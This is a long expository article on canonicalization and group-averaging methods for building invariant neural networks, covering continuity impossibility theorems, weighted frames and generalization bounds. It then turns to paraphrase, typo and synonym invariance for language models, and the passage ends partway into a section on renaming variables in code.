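Dym and colleagues prove that a canonicalization keeps every continuous f continuous if and only if the canonicalization is continuous. For two or more points in the plane, neither sorting by the first coordinate nor any other canonicalization is continuous.

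### Why every rule has to jump

Suppose a rule for ordering two points lists (1, 0) before (−1, 0), and the pair then turns slowly around the origin. The points stay far apart, so changing their order at any moment would make the output jump. A continuous rule must therefore keep the same point first throughout. After a half turn, the points have swapped places and the set is the same as at the start, but the rule now lists (−1, 0) first, so it isn't invariant.

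Sorting real numbers is continuous because two points on a line can't switch order without meeting, and when they meet, swapping them changes nothing.

Dym and colleagues use a general version of this argument. The quotient map q sends each input to its orbit. A canonicalization picks one member of each orbit, so it defines a right inverse of q, meaning a map s from orbits to inputs with q(s(o)) = o for every orbit o. If the canonicalization is continuous, so is s, but for many groups no continuous s exists, for topological reasons.

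The simplest example is the group of integer shifts of the number line, where x is equivalent to x + k for every integer k. Keeping only the fractional part is a canonicalization, but it jumps from 0.999 to 0 as x reaches 1. The proof that every canonicalization jumps has four steps:

1. Moving from 0 to 1 on the line passes through every orbit once and returns to the orbit of 0. The orbits therefore form a circle, and q wraps the line around it.
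2. Suppose s is a continuous right inverse. As o travels once around the circle, s(o) moves along the line and ends where it began, so it traces a closed loop.
3. Every loop on a line can shrink continuously to a point. For example, we can multiply all its positions by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.
4. Applying q at every stage of the shrinking gives a continuously changing loop on the circle. It starts as q(s(o)) = o, which goes around once, and ends as a single point, which goes around zero times. But the number of times a loop goes around a circle is a whole number, so it can't change continuously from 1 to 0.

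This case also has a shorter proof. If c is a canonicalization, c(x) − x is always a whole number, so it is constant if c is continuous. Then c(1) = c(0) + 1, but c(1) must equal c(0) because 0 and 1 are equivalent. The argument with loops is more useful because it extends to other groups.

### Which symmetries allow a continuous canonicalization?

The table gives the results for n points in d dimensions.

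| Symmetry | A continuous canonicalization exists | None exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting all points together | Always | Never the case |
| Reordering two or more points | d = 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| Rotating about the origin (d ≥ 2) | n < d | n ≥ d |
| Rotating and reflecting | n ≤ d | n > d |

A program can canonicalize a single point in the plane by rotating it onto the positive horizontal axis. The result depends only on the point's distance from the origin, so it is continuous. With two points, the program can rotate both so that the first lands on that axis, but the result can jump when the first point passes through the origin. Suppose the second point is at (1, 0). The program does nothing when the first point is at (0.001, 0), but when the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), the program makes a half turn, which sends the second point to (−1, 0).

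Dym and colleagues show that every rule fails here by considering pairs of points whose squared distances from the origin add up to 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional sphere in four-dimensional space, and their orbits under rotation form an ordinary sphere. A continuous right inverse would map the ordinary sphere into the three-dimensional one, where its image could shrink to a point, which leads to the same kind of contradiction as before. The proof extends to higher dimensions by induction.

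When n ≤ d, rotations and reflections have a continuous canonical form. The dot products between the points don't change under these transformations, and they determine the points up to a rotation or reflection. If the columns of X are the points, the dot products form the matrix XᵀX, and the canonical form is its matrix square root (XᵀX)^(1/2). For a single number x, this is √(x²) = |x|. But if a sign flip acts on a pair of numbers, so that (a, b) is equivalent to (−a, −b), there is no continuous canonical form. Moving from (1, 0) halfway around the unit circle to (−1, 0) gives the same contradiction as the two rotating points.

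Training can't remove the canonicalizer's jumps, though the task network may learn to give similar outputs on both sides of them. Dym and colleagues measured this in equiadapt, the code library for the learned canonicalizers of the previous section, after training it on 3D shapes. They compared pairs of inputs close to a set of points that all lie in the same direction from the origin. The canonicalizer's outputs for these pairs differed by 111% on average, compared with 0.002% near an ordinary set of points. The task network removed most of this difference, so the whole model's outputs differed by only 4.1%, but that was still about 45 times the 0.09% near an ordinary set. In other models a jump could change the prediction entirely. A bound on how fast f changes doesn't prevent this, which matters for the robustness certificates discussed in a later section.

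### Why averaging over a few orderings doesn't help

Instead of choosing one transformation, a model can average over several, using the frames that Puny and colleagues introduced in 2021. A frame assigns to each input x a nonempty set F(x) of group elements, and the model returns the mean of f(g⁻¹x) over all g in F(x). The result is invariant if the frame transforms with the input, meaning that F(gx) = gF(x) for every group element g. A frame that always contains one element is a canonicalization, and a frame that always contains the whole group gives full group averaging.

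For example, a program can rotate a set of points in space so that the directions in which they spread most line up with the coordinate axes. Each direction can point either way along its axis, which gives 2³ = 8 poses if reflections are allowed, and frame averaging averages the network's output over all eight. But if the points spread equally in two directions, those directions are not uniquely determined, and a tiny movement of the points can turn them a long way.

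For reordering two or more points in at least two dimensions, Dym and colleagues prove that only the frame with all n! orderings keeps every continuous f continuous. The idea is as follows:

1. Take a list x of distinct points. Its n! reorderings are all different, so there is a continuous f that equals 1 near one of them, g⁻¹x, and 0 near the others.
2. The frame average of f is 1/|F(x)| if F(x) contains g, and 0 otherwise. If the average is continuous, a small movement of x can therefore neither add g to the frame nor remove it.
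3. In two or more dimensions, distinct points can move from any arrangement to any other without meeting. So F(x) must be the same set for all lists of distinct points.
4. In particular, F(gx) = F(x). Since also F(gx) = gF(x), the set F(x) doesn't change when every element is multiplied by g. This holds for every g, and the only nonempty set with this property is the whole group.

A frame that preserves continuity therefore needs at least as much computation as full averaging for these inputs. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite frame preserves continuity.

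### Weighted frames

The second step of the proof fails if the members of a frame can have unequal weights, because an ordering's weight can fall gradually to zero before the ordering leaves the frame. Dym and colleagues use this to build weighted frames that preserve continuity.

Given two distinct points in the plane, a program can sort them once by first coordinate and once by second coordinate, and run f on both lists. It weights each output in proportion to the gap between the points in the coordinate used for sorting. For (0, 1) and (0.001, 0), the gaps are 0.001 and 1, so the weights are about 0.001 and 0.999.

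Let f again return the height of the first point on the list. Sorting by second coordinate always puts the lower point first, so the resulting list contributes 0. The table shows what happens as the second point moves past the first, which stays at (0, 1).

| Second point | Sort by first coordinate, then apply f | Weighted frame |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.091 |
| (0.001, 0) | 1 | 0.001 |
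| (−0.001, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The order by first coordinate still flips, but its weight is almost zero when it does. Reordering the input points changes neither the sorted lists nor the gaps, so the result is exactly invariant.

With more points, the program sorts them along several directions and weights each order by the smallest gap between any two points along that direction. At least one direction must be free of ties, or all the weights would be zero. Two different points in the plane tie along only one direction, so n(n − 1)/2 + 1 different directions are always enough (46 for ten points). Dym and colleagues show that almost any (n − 1)d directions are enough for n distinct points in d dimensions, and that this method can't work with fewer. Ten points in the plane therefore need 18 directions, and so 18 runs.

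This frame fails when two points coincide, because they tie in every direction. A larger frame handles this case by weighting each order by the share of all directions that produce it. For ten points in the plane, it can contain up to 90 orders. For rotations in the plane, a weighted frame needs only n members, one per point. Each member rotates its point onto the positive axis, and its weight shrinks as that point approaches the origin.

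Outputs that should rotate with the input need an extra condition, because f may ignore the symmetry of an input. For example, if all the points are at the origin, an equivariant model must output the zero vector. In the plane, subtracting f(0) from f's output ensures this.

Dym and colleagues tested frames on handwritten digits, each converted to 100 points in random order. An ordinary network classified 25.5% correctly, and sorting the points by first coordinate raised this to 85.6%. Evaluating the two weighted frames exactly for 100 points takes a lot of computation, so the researchers sampled from the frames. One sample per digit gave about 75%, five gave about 86%, and 25 gave 88.4% and 88.7% for the two frames. Continuity seems to help, but the gain of three points over sorting took 25 network runs per digit instead of one. Sampling also loses the exact invariance that sorting keeps.

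### Does canonicalization generalize worse?

A jump can also make learning harder, because the network receives very different versions of similar examples. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) study this in *When and How to Canonize* using covering numbers. The covering number N of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it. If N is small, even a modest training set is enough to have an example near most new inputs.

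The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

2L(a + b)ε + M·√((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m).

Here m is the number of training examples, and M is the largest possible loss. The constants L, a and b limit how fast the loss, the network and the correct answer can change with their inputs. For a canonicalized model, a describes the network after canonicalization, so the jumps do not make it infinite. What distinguishes the methods is the set that the balls have to cover:

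- For an unconstrained network, it is the set of all inputs.
- For a canonicalized network, it is the set of canonical forms.
- For an invariant or group-averaged network, it is the set of orbits, where the distance between two orbits is the distance between their closest members.

Covering the canonical forms takes no more balls than covering all inputs, because every canonical form is an input. It takes at least as many as covering the orbits, because any cover of the canonical forms also gives a cover of the orbits. The bound for a canonicalized model therefore lies between the bound based on all inputs and the bound based on orbits. For a finite group, the largest of the three covering numbers is at most |G| times the smallest, so the choice of method matters little when the group is small.

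In the best case, a canonicalization preserves the distances between orbits, as do taking the absolute value of a number, sorting a list of numbers and centering a set of points. A discontinuous canonicalization can't preserve these distances. For example, let c(x) be |x| if |x| > 1/2 and −|x| otherwise. Inputs near 1/2 and −1/2 still form two clusters, one near each value, as they did before canonicalization. This c is invariant, but if all the data lie near these two values, its bound is no better than that of an unconstrained network.

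### Two ways to sort points

Lexicographic sorting orders points by their first coordinate, breaks ties by the second, and so on. If all the points have nearly the same first coordinate, tiny differences in it decide the order, and the other coordinates can appear in almost any sequence. Sorting therefore leaves much of the variation in order that it should remove.

An alternative is to order the points along a Hilbert curve, a path that passes through every cell of a fine grid and always moves to a neighboring cell. Points that are close on the curve are also close in space, but points that are close in space can be far apart on the curve, so this ordering has jumps too. Point Transformer V3, a leading network for 3D point data, uses this ordering.

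Sverdlov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed radius, the covering number of lexicographically sorted lists (the fewest balls of that radius that cover them all) grows exponentially with the number of points, while that of Hilbert-ordered lists grows only polynomially. Suppose n points lie in the unit square, the radius is 1/4, and the distance between two lists is the largest difference in any coordinate. Covering the lexicographically sorted lists then takes at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ balls, while covering the permutation orbits takes at most (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6. For 1,000 points, these bounds are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ and 168 million.

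But the polynomial for Hilbert ordering has a very high degree, 128 on a fine grid in this example, so the upper limit falls below 2ⁿ⁺¹ only at somewhat more than 400 points. At 1,000 points, the upper limit is about 10¹⁷². No training set comes close to either number, so we can use the bounds to rank the two methods but not to predict their errors.

Sverdlov and colleagues also caution that the bounds may be far from the true gap and that the constants may differ between methods. They therefore only conjecture that invariant and averaged models perform better than canonicalized ones, and that canonicalized models perform better than unconstrained ones.

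Their experiments mostly match this ranking. The table shows results on ModelNet, a collection of 3D shapes with 10-class and 40-class versions. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Test accuracy, 10 classes | Test accuracy, 40 classes | Gap, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.3% | 44.1% | 55.9 |
| Lexicographic sorting | 76.2% | 69.2% | 25.6 |
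| Hilbert ordering | 78.2% | 74.2% | 8.2 |
| Deep Sets | 81.3% | 75.5% | 3.9 |

The first three rows use the same kind of network, so the advantage of Hilbert ordering over lexicographic sorting comes from the order. Deep Sets' different architecture may explain part of its lead. A cleaner comparison of averaging and canonicalization uses the eight axis directions from the earlier example. With the same network, averaging over all eight gave 76.0% on the 40 classes, and a rule that picks one gave 74.2%.

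On rotated digits, averaging over four quarter turns gave 97.3% accuracy, and the learned canonicalizer of Kaba and colleagues gave 96.5%. But in Kaba and colleagues' own test, the canonicalizer reached about 97.6%, slightly more than the averaged network. The difference is small enough that training details could reverse it.

According to Sverdlov and colleagues, however, Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved in 2025 that canonicalized models have a lower approximation error than averaged ones in some settings. Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best possible weights. Averaging can increase it, as in the first section's toy example, where the averaged function gave two pairs the same output and the sorted one didn't. More training data shrinks the generalization gap but not the approximation error, so with enough data the canonicalized model can be better overall. The two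 results don't conflict, because a model's total error depends on both quantities.

In *Approximating invariant functions with the sorting trick is theoretically justified*, Chaimanowong and Zhu (2024) also bound the approximation error of canonicalization for kernel methods, which use functions (kernels) that measure how similar two inputs are. They suggest that theorists had paid little attention to canonicalization because it makes functions discontinuous or non-differentiable.

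### Letting the network choose its own pose

The impossibility theorem assumes that the canonical form depends only on the input. In *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, Lin and Levie let it depend on the network as well. Their main method is for classification. For each class j, the network has an output f_j, and the model computes

F_j(x) = max over g of f_j(gx).

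For each class, such as "horse", the program searches for the rotation of the photograph that gives the highest network score for that class. It then returns the class with the highest score. These scores are invariant for the same reason as in the previous section's energy method.

The maxima F_j are also continuous. Suppose x and x′ are so close that f_j(gx) and f_j(gx′) differ by less than ε for every g. If g is the rotation that maximizes f_j(gx), then F_j(x′) ≥ f_j(gx′) > F_j(x) − ε. Swapping x and x′ gives the reverse bound, so F_j(x) and F_j(x′) differ by less than ε.

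The chosen rotation can still jump, but only when two rotations tie for the highest score. Because the score is the model's output, the output doesn't jump with it. In the energy method, a separate function chooses the rotation, so two rotations can have equal energy while f gives them very different outputs. For the two points at the start of this section, the larger value of f over the two orders is 1 wherever the second point moves along the horizontal axis, so the jump disappears.

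The method can also represent every continuous invariant function, because taking the maximum leaves an invariant function unchanged. Lin and Levie tested it on ModelNet shapes in random orientations, using two standard networks for point data.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 88.6% |
| Larger training set with rotated copies | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Equivariant layers | 77.2% | 90.2% |
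| Learned canonicalization | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Adaptive canonicalization | 81.1% | 91.6% |

The gains over learned canonicalization are about 1.5 points, and the accuracies vary by roughly one point between runs. For a finite group, the method runs the large network as many times as full averaging does, so it loses the main advantage of canonicalization. For continuous rotations, Lin and Levie sample some rotations, keep the best one for each class and improve it with a few steps of gradient ascent on the score. This search can miss the maximum, so the invariance is only approximate. The theory covers classification, and they leave regression to future work.

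### What continuity means for text

None of these impossibility results applies to sorting answer options alphabetically, because the proofs move an input along a continuous path and no such path leads from one text to another. If all texts are at least some minimum distance apart, every function on texts is continuous. Lin and Levie similarly treat graphs with different numbers of nodes as infinitely far apart, so their continuity theorem doesn't limit how much the output can change when someone adds a node.

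A weaker version of the problem remains, because a small edit can change the order of the whole list. Suppose a question has the options "cat" and "dog", and someone edits them one letter at a time. The second option changes from "dog" to "dig" to "pig", then the first from "cat" to "cot" to "cog" to "dog", and then the second from "pig" to "pit" to "pat" to "cat". The options have traded places without ever being identical, so this is the text version of the half turn. Any rule that ignores the original order must give the same list at the start and at the end, so at least one of the eight edits must make it swap the options. Alphabetical order swaps them at the last edit, which changes the prompt from "dog, pat" to "cat, dog", so a change of one letter replaces the words in both positions.

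For text, a useful requirement is therefore a limit on how much the output may change per edit. This limit can't be strict for all edits, since changing "heaviest" to "lightest" in a question should change the answer. Language models turn words into vectors, which can be varied continuously, but most points between two word vectors correspond to no word. Continuity in these vectors therefore doesn't guarantee similar answers to two similar texts.

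## Why do paraphrases not form a group?

The exact guarantees for text so far cover changes that a short program can make, such as reordering the options or swapping "he" and "she". Users of language models often also want "What is the capital of France?" to get the same answer as "Which city serves as France's capital?" and every other wording of the question.

The ordinary rules for rewording a text without changing its meaning do not form a group, for several reasons. The simplest is that some rules have no inverse. If the rules did form a group, group averaging would make a network invariant to rewording.

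### Rewording can lose information

Linguists usually count sentences with approximately the same meaning as paraphrases. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 operations that produce such paraphrases. One of them replaces a phrase with a more general or more specific one, so "Pat is flying in this Saturday" can become "Pat is flying in this weekend". The same operation can turn "Pat is flying in this Sunday" into the same sentence. No rule can undo this operation, because it would have to turn one sentence back into two different ones.

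Canonicalization doesn't need an inverse, so a program could still replace both days with "this weekend" before the model receives the text. The model would then be exactly invariant, but its input would no longer specify which day to meet Pat.

Swapping two phrases, instead of replacing one with the other, loses no information. If every "slim" becomes "slender" and every "slender" becomes "slim", applying the rule twice restores the text. This is a valid action of a two-element group, but it doesn't always preserve the meaning. For example, "The company must slim down" becomes "The company must slender down".

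### A substitution that is safe in one sentence can be wrong in another

"Chris is shorter than Pat" means the same as "Pat is taller than Chris". The rule that turns the first sentence into the second swaps the two things compared and replaces "shorter" with "taller". Applied to "The film is shorter than the book", it gives "The book is taller than the film", which means something different.

Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations, 21 of them with the condition that they apply only "in the appropriate context". One of the other four changes a sentence from active to passive, but even this can alter the meaning. "Everyone here speaks two languages" allows each person to speak a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" suggests that they all share the same two.

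Bhagat and Hovy tested each of their operations on ten sentences, and two annotators judged whether the results were paraphrases. The table shows the average share they accepted for five of the operations.

| Operation | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube / Google acquired YouTube | 95% |
| Active to passive | Pat loves Chris / Chris is loved by Pat | 85% |
| Pronoun to noun | because she is smart / because Chris is smart | 70% |
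| Antonym with negation | Pat ate / Pat did not starve | 65% |
| Device to operator | The plane took off / The pilot took off | 30% |

These percentages are rough because the samples are small. The researchers also checked beforehand that each sentence used the word in the intended sense, so the rates would probably be lower on arbitrary text.

A program can apply an exchange only where it preserves the meaning and leave other sentences unchanged. This is still a group action if the test for preserved meaning gives the same result before and after the exchange. But the test has to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is the problem the group was supposed to solve. For a short list of words, people can write such tests by hand, as the next section describes.

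### Small differences add up

Being in the same orbit is a transitive relation, because if one group element turns x into y and another turns y into z, their composition turns x into z. Sameness of meaning, as people judge it, is not transitive.

One of Bhagat and Hovy's operations replaces a number with an approximately equal one, and their example pairs "at least 23" with "about 25". Suppose we start with "about 23 guests are coming" and increase the number by the same proportion 18 times. Each step is as small as the one in their example, but we end up with "about 103 guests are coming".

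If a model gives equal outputs for each neighboring pair in the chain, it also gives equal outputs for the two ends. Asked whether a room for 50 people is big enough, it would have to give the same answer for 23 guests and for 103. A model that is exactly invariant to a relation that isn't transitive must therefore give the same output for any two inputs connected by a chain.

Words form chains too. Bhagat and Hovy give "slim", "slender" and "skinny" as paraphrases of each other, and one could continue with "scrawny" and "emaciated". In separate examples, they pair "Google bought YouTube" with "Google must buy YouTube" and with "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". They don't claim that these last two are paraphrases of each other, and a company can be in talks about a purchase that it doesn't have to make.

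Requiring paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning would avoid chains, since exact sameness is transitive. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning. Roughly, the phrase "a slim thing that is not slender" describes something slim but does not describe something slender, so "slim" and "slender" are not interchangeable when we talk about descriptions.

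The later article *A reconception of meaning* rejects this argument because the argument in effect tests words inside quotation marks, where any two words differ. For example, "slim" has four letters and "slender" has seven. Both sides treat likeness of meaning as a matter of degree, relative to the contexts that matter for a given purpose.

If Goodman is right that no two different texts have exactly the same meaning, each text is equivalent only to itself, and invariance to paraphrase guarantees only that identical texts get the same output. If we instead count texts as paraphrases when their meanings are similar enough, a chain of paraphrases can again connect texts with different meanings.

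People also disagree about where the cutoff lies. Bhagat and Hovy's two annotators had a kappa of 0.66, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) had a semantics researcher and a student label sentence pairs that were rated highly similar in an earlier dataset. The top score in that dataset is supposed to indicate a paraphrase, but the labels agreed with it only moderately, and both annotators rejected some top-scored pairs. According to *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, such disagreements are common even when annotators have extensive manuals.

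These studies compare different people, so they don't test whether one person's judgments are transitive. But they suggest there is no single agreed paraphrase relation to build into a network.

### Doesn't every equivalence relation come from a group?

A mathematician could object that groups are far more flexible than these word-level rules. For any set with an equivalence relation, the permutations that keep each member within its own class form a group, because the identity is one of them and composing or undoing them also keeps each member in its class. If x and y are in the same class, the group contains the permutation that swaps x and y and leaves everything else alone, so the orbits are exactly the classes.

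If sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation, there is a group of paraphrases. This holds even when the valid paraphrases of a phrase depend on its context, because a permutation can change each text differently.

The permutations that only swap paraphrases with each other do form a group, but this group doesn't help a designer. Suppose we have three questions about the capital of France and two about the height of Mont Blanc. The group has 3! × 2! = 12 members, and to write them down we must already know which questions belong together. But then we don't need the group, because a table that maps each question to one chosen question from its class is already a canonicalization and needs only one run of the model.

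A program can list all 24 orderings of four answer options, even for a new question, because the permutation group determines which prompts are equivalent. Nobody has a comparable rule that generates all the texts with a given meaning and no others.

For some purposes we can define an exact equivalence relation on questions, such as having the same correct answer, and a useful model should be invariant to it. But the model would need a question's answer to find its class, so it would have to solve the task before it could apply the method.

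Suppose instead that a program could judge whether any two texts are equivalent. It could then go through a fixed list of all texts and choose the first one it judges equivalent to the input. If its judgments form an equivalence relation, this is an exact canonicalization, but it is far too slow to be practical.

The method fails if the program's equivalence test is not transitive. Suppose the program accepts differences of up to 2 guests and maps each text to the first one in the list that it treats as equivalent. If the list contains texts with 23, 25 and 27 guests, in that order, the program maps 23 to 23, 25 to 23, and 27 to 25. The texts with 25 and 27 guests get different representatives, even though the program treats them as equivalent.

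Judgments like these don't define classes, so the permutation argument doesn't apply. A designer can force classes by merging or cutting the chains, which the next section discusses.

### What averaging over generated paraphrases achieves

Even without a group, a program can combine a language model's answers to several paraphrases of a prompt. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*. One call to the model produces the paraphrases, a separate call answers each one, and the most common answer is returned.

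Unlike the set of transformed copies in group averaging, the set of generated paraphrases depends on which version of the prompt the program starts from. Two equivalent prompts lead to two different sets of paraphrases, so the votes can differ.

An example from the paper shows how this can happen. An economics question consists only of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings. The correct one is that they lower the amount of the product sold domestically. The model chose a wrong ending for the original and for two rewordings close to it, but the correct one for two rewordings that mentioned domestic sales. If a user had typed one of these more explicit versions, most of its paraphrases would probably have been explicit too, and the vote would have favored the correct answer more strongly. (The paper reports three votes for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, but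 the answers it lists add up the other way round.)

Kozodoi and colleagues compared paraphrasing the prompt with adding random typos to it and with repeating it unchanged. They tested the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table shows the gain in accuracy over a single answer, in percentage points, and how often the answers in a vote disagreed. The second column covers five of the benchmarks.

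| Method | Gain in accuracy | Votes that were not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.79 | 27.4% |
| Typos | 1.25 | 37.8% |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.92 | 22.8% |

Paraphrasing a prompt has a small but statistically significant advantage over repeating it, about 21 more correct answers in 2,400 questions. Answers to paraphrases disagreed only slightly more often than answers to the same prompt, so much of the disagreement comes from random sampling rather than wording. The gain also shrank for larger, stronger models, falling on a multilingual benchmark from 2.75 points for Haiku to 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus.

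All of these gains are in accuracy. Kozodoi and colleagues did not measure whether voting makes the final answers to two equivalent prompts agree more often, so the results don't establish even approximate invariance.

Generated paraphrases can also change the meaning. Tahmasebi and Weber measured this by having Phi-4-mini reword descriptions of graphs. They used a second model call to extract the list of edges from each rewording, and kept the rewording only if the list was exactly right. They kept 88% of the rewordings for 12-node graphs and 67% for 24-node graphs, though elsewhere the paper gives 14 of 24, or 58%, for the larger graphs. Some of the rejected rewordings may have been correct, because the extraction can make mistakes.

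Averaging over the rewordings that passed gave the right number of edges for 87% of the 24-node graphs, while averaging over exact renumberings gave the right number for all of them. When Qwen2.5-7B, which answered the questions, also wrote the paraphrases, many of them were nearly identical, and they did not significantly improve edge counting.

The check was possible only because the program had the true list of edges. But a program that has this list can renumber the graph exactly, so it doesn't need paraphrases.

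### Groups that act on the structure behind a prompt

Tahmasebi and Weber point out that most rewritings of interest are exact group actions if the program applies them to the structure behind the prompt, such as a graph or a list of options, and then writes the result in a fixed format.

The format matters because the group laws can fail for raw text. Suppose a user writes a graph's only edge as "2-1". A program exchanges the labels 1 and 3 and writes the smaller label first, which gives "2-3". Exchanging the labels again gives "1-2", although two exchanges should restore the original "2-1". The graph itself is unchanged, so the exchange is a group action on graphs. It is also a group action on texts if they all use the fixed format.

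A program can use this in three steps:

1. It extracts the structure from the user's text.
2. It puts the structure into canonical form, or applies every group element to it.
3. It writes each result in the fixed format and passes it to the model.

The model's answer now depends on the user's text only through the extracted structure, so the model treats two texts identically if their structures are the same or differ only by a group element. This also covers some paraphrases. For example, "Which is heaviest: an ant, a red fox or a blue whale?" and "Name the heaviest of these: blue whale, ant, red fox" can both become a request for the heaviest member of the same set.

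The guarantee's scope depends on how the program extracts the options. If the user fills in a form with one field per option, there is nothing to misread. For example, in free text the program has to decide whether "salt and pepper, oil, vinegar" lists three options or four. If it finds three in one wording and four in another, the guarantee doesn't cover that pair of wordings.

Names cause similar problems. To swap Pat and Chris throughout a story, the program has to find every mention of them, including nicknames, and change pronouns where necessary. A language model can extract structure from many more kinds of text than fixed rules can, but its mistakes may depend on the wording, so the result may still change when the text is paraphrased.

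The designer also has to decide what the structure should contain. For a puzzle about who is tallest, the structure only needs to record who is taller than whom, so "Pat is taller than Chris" and "Chris is shorter than Pat" are exactly equivalent. For a medical question, recording only "chest pain" would make "a bit of discomfort in my chest" equivalent to "crushing pain in my chest", and the model would have to give both patients the same advice.

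## What can be guaranteed for typos, synonyms and variable names?

Canonicalization requires dividing inputs into equivalence classes, which don't have to come from a group. Similar spelling or meaning doesn't define such classes, because a chain of small differences can connect very different texts. A designer can still create classes, either by merging all the texts in a chain or by cutting the chain somewhere. Invariance is then guaranteed exactly within each class, even if people would group the texts differently.

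### Merging words that share a misspelling

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, did this for typos. They allow one typo in every word, which can insert, delete or replace a letter or swap two neighboring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, too many to run a classifier on each.

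One typo turns "at" into "aut", and one typo also turns "aunt" into "aut". A program that reads "aut" can't tell which word the writer intended, so an encoding that ignores typos has to give "at" and "aunt" the same code. Jones and colleagues therefore build a graph of the 100,000 most common words and connect two words if they share a misspelling. They illustrate the problem with five words, which have these connections:

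- "at" and "aunt" share "aut".
- "at" and "abet" share "aet".
- "aunt" and "abet" share "abnt".
- "abet" and "about" share "abot".
- "about" and "abrupt" share "abrut".

The simplest encoding puts all connected words into one cluster and replaces each with the cluster's most frequent word. All five words and their misspellings become "at". Typos in these words no longer change the classifier's input, but the classifier also can't distinguish "about" from "aunt".

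Cutting the connection between "abet" and "about" gives two clusters, one with "at", "aunt" and "abet" and the other with "about" and "abrupt". The misspelling "abot" could now come from either cluster. Jones and colleagues assign such a misspelling to the most frequent word it could come from, here "about". The table shows how many different codes each word can receive, counting the word itself and all its misspellings. I assume the words run from most to least frequent.

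| Clusters | at | about | aunt | abrupt | abet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Every word alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Typos rarely change a word's code when clusters are coarse, but fine clusters keep more information. To balance the two, Jones and colleagues score each clustering in two ways. The stability score is minus the average number of codes per word, weighted by word frequency. The second score penalizes merging two words with frequencies p and q by 2pq/(p + q). This penalty is 0.01 if each word makes up 1% of all text, but only about 0.0002 if one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, so a rare word can join a frequent one with almost no penalty. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves a weighted sum of the two scores, until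 no merge helps.

With one cluster per connected group, the encoding is exactly invariant to typos in the listed words, though a typo can still turn an unlisted word into a misspelling of a listed one. With finer clusters, some sentences have several possible encodings, but the program can run the classifier on all of them. This check covers every allowed typo, but only for one input at a time. Jones and colleagues report that most sentences had fewer than nine possible encodings, both in the test task with the highest share of single-encoding sentences and in the one with the lowest.

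### What the typo encodings cost

The table shows average accuracy on six text classification tasks, in percent. All the systems use BERT, a language model from 2018.

| System | No typos | Worst-case typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | at most 6.6 |
| BERT, also trained on misspelled text | 83.1 | at most 12.2 |
| Learned typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | at most 35.3 |
| One cluster per connected group, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.0 |
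| Finer clusters, then BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The results for the first three systems are only upper limits, because they come from a limited search for typos that fool the systems, and a longer search might find more. The encodings make BERT far more robust, but the better one lowers the score on text without typos by ten points.

Some typos have a natural canonical form. If an attacker can reorder only the inner letters of a word, the word can be encoded as its first letter, its sorted inner letters and its last letter, which scrambling does not change. "Form" and "from" then get the same code, but most words have their own. With this encoding, accuracy was 81.4% with and without scrambling, while a limited attack reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

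### Synonym encoding

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to words with similar meanings. It represents words as vectors and treats two words as synonyms if their vectors are close. The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code, the algorithm gives it the code of its closest synonym that has one, or uses the word itself as the code if none does. It then gives the word's code to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

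The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the words. Suppose "slim", "slender", "skinny" and "scrawny" form a chain in which only neighbors count as synonyms. If the algorithm visits them in this order, all four get the code "slim". If it visits "slim" first and "scrawny" second, "slender" gets the code "slim" and "skinny" gets the code "scrawny". Swapping "slender" and "skinny" then changes the classifier's input, even though they are synonyms.

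The team tested the encoding with three attacks that replace words with synonyms. On film reviews, the encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on unchanged text from 92.3% to 89.5%. The most damaging attack reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 24.5% and the encoded version's to 89.3%. On a harder task, sorting questions into ten topics, a small convolutional network with the encoding had 65.8% accuracy on unchanged text and 49.4% under the most damaging attack. An attack can succeed only by changing the encoded text, so some substitutions must have replaced a word with one from a different cluster.

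Classifying whole texts also hides much of the information loss caused by grouping words into clusters. When the team replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words, an ordinary network's accuracy at naming the topic fell by only 2.4 points. The answer to a question about a contract or a medicine can depend on a single word, so these results don't show that synonym encoding is harmless for a current language model.

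### Renaming variables

Program code has a cleaner symmetry. Consistently renaming a function's internal variables doesn't change what the program does, however different the new names are, as long as they don't clash with others.

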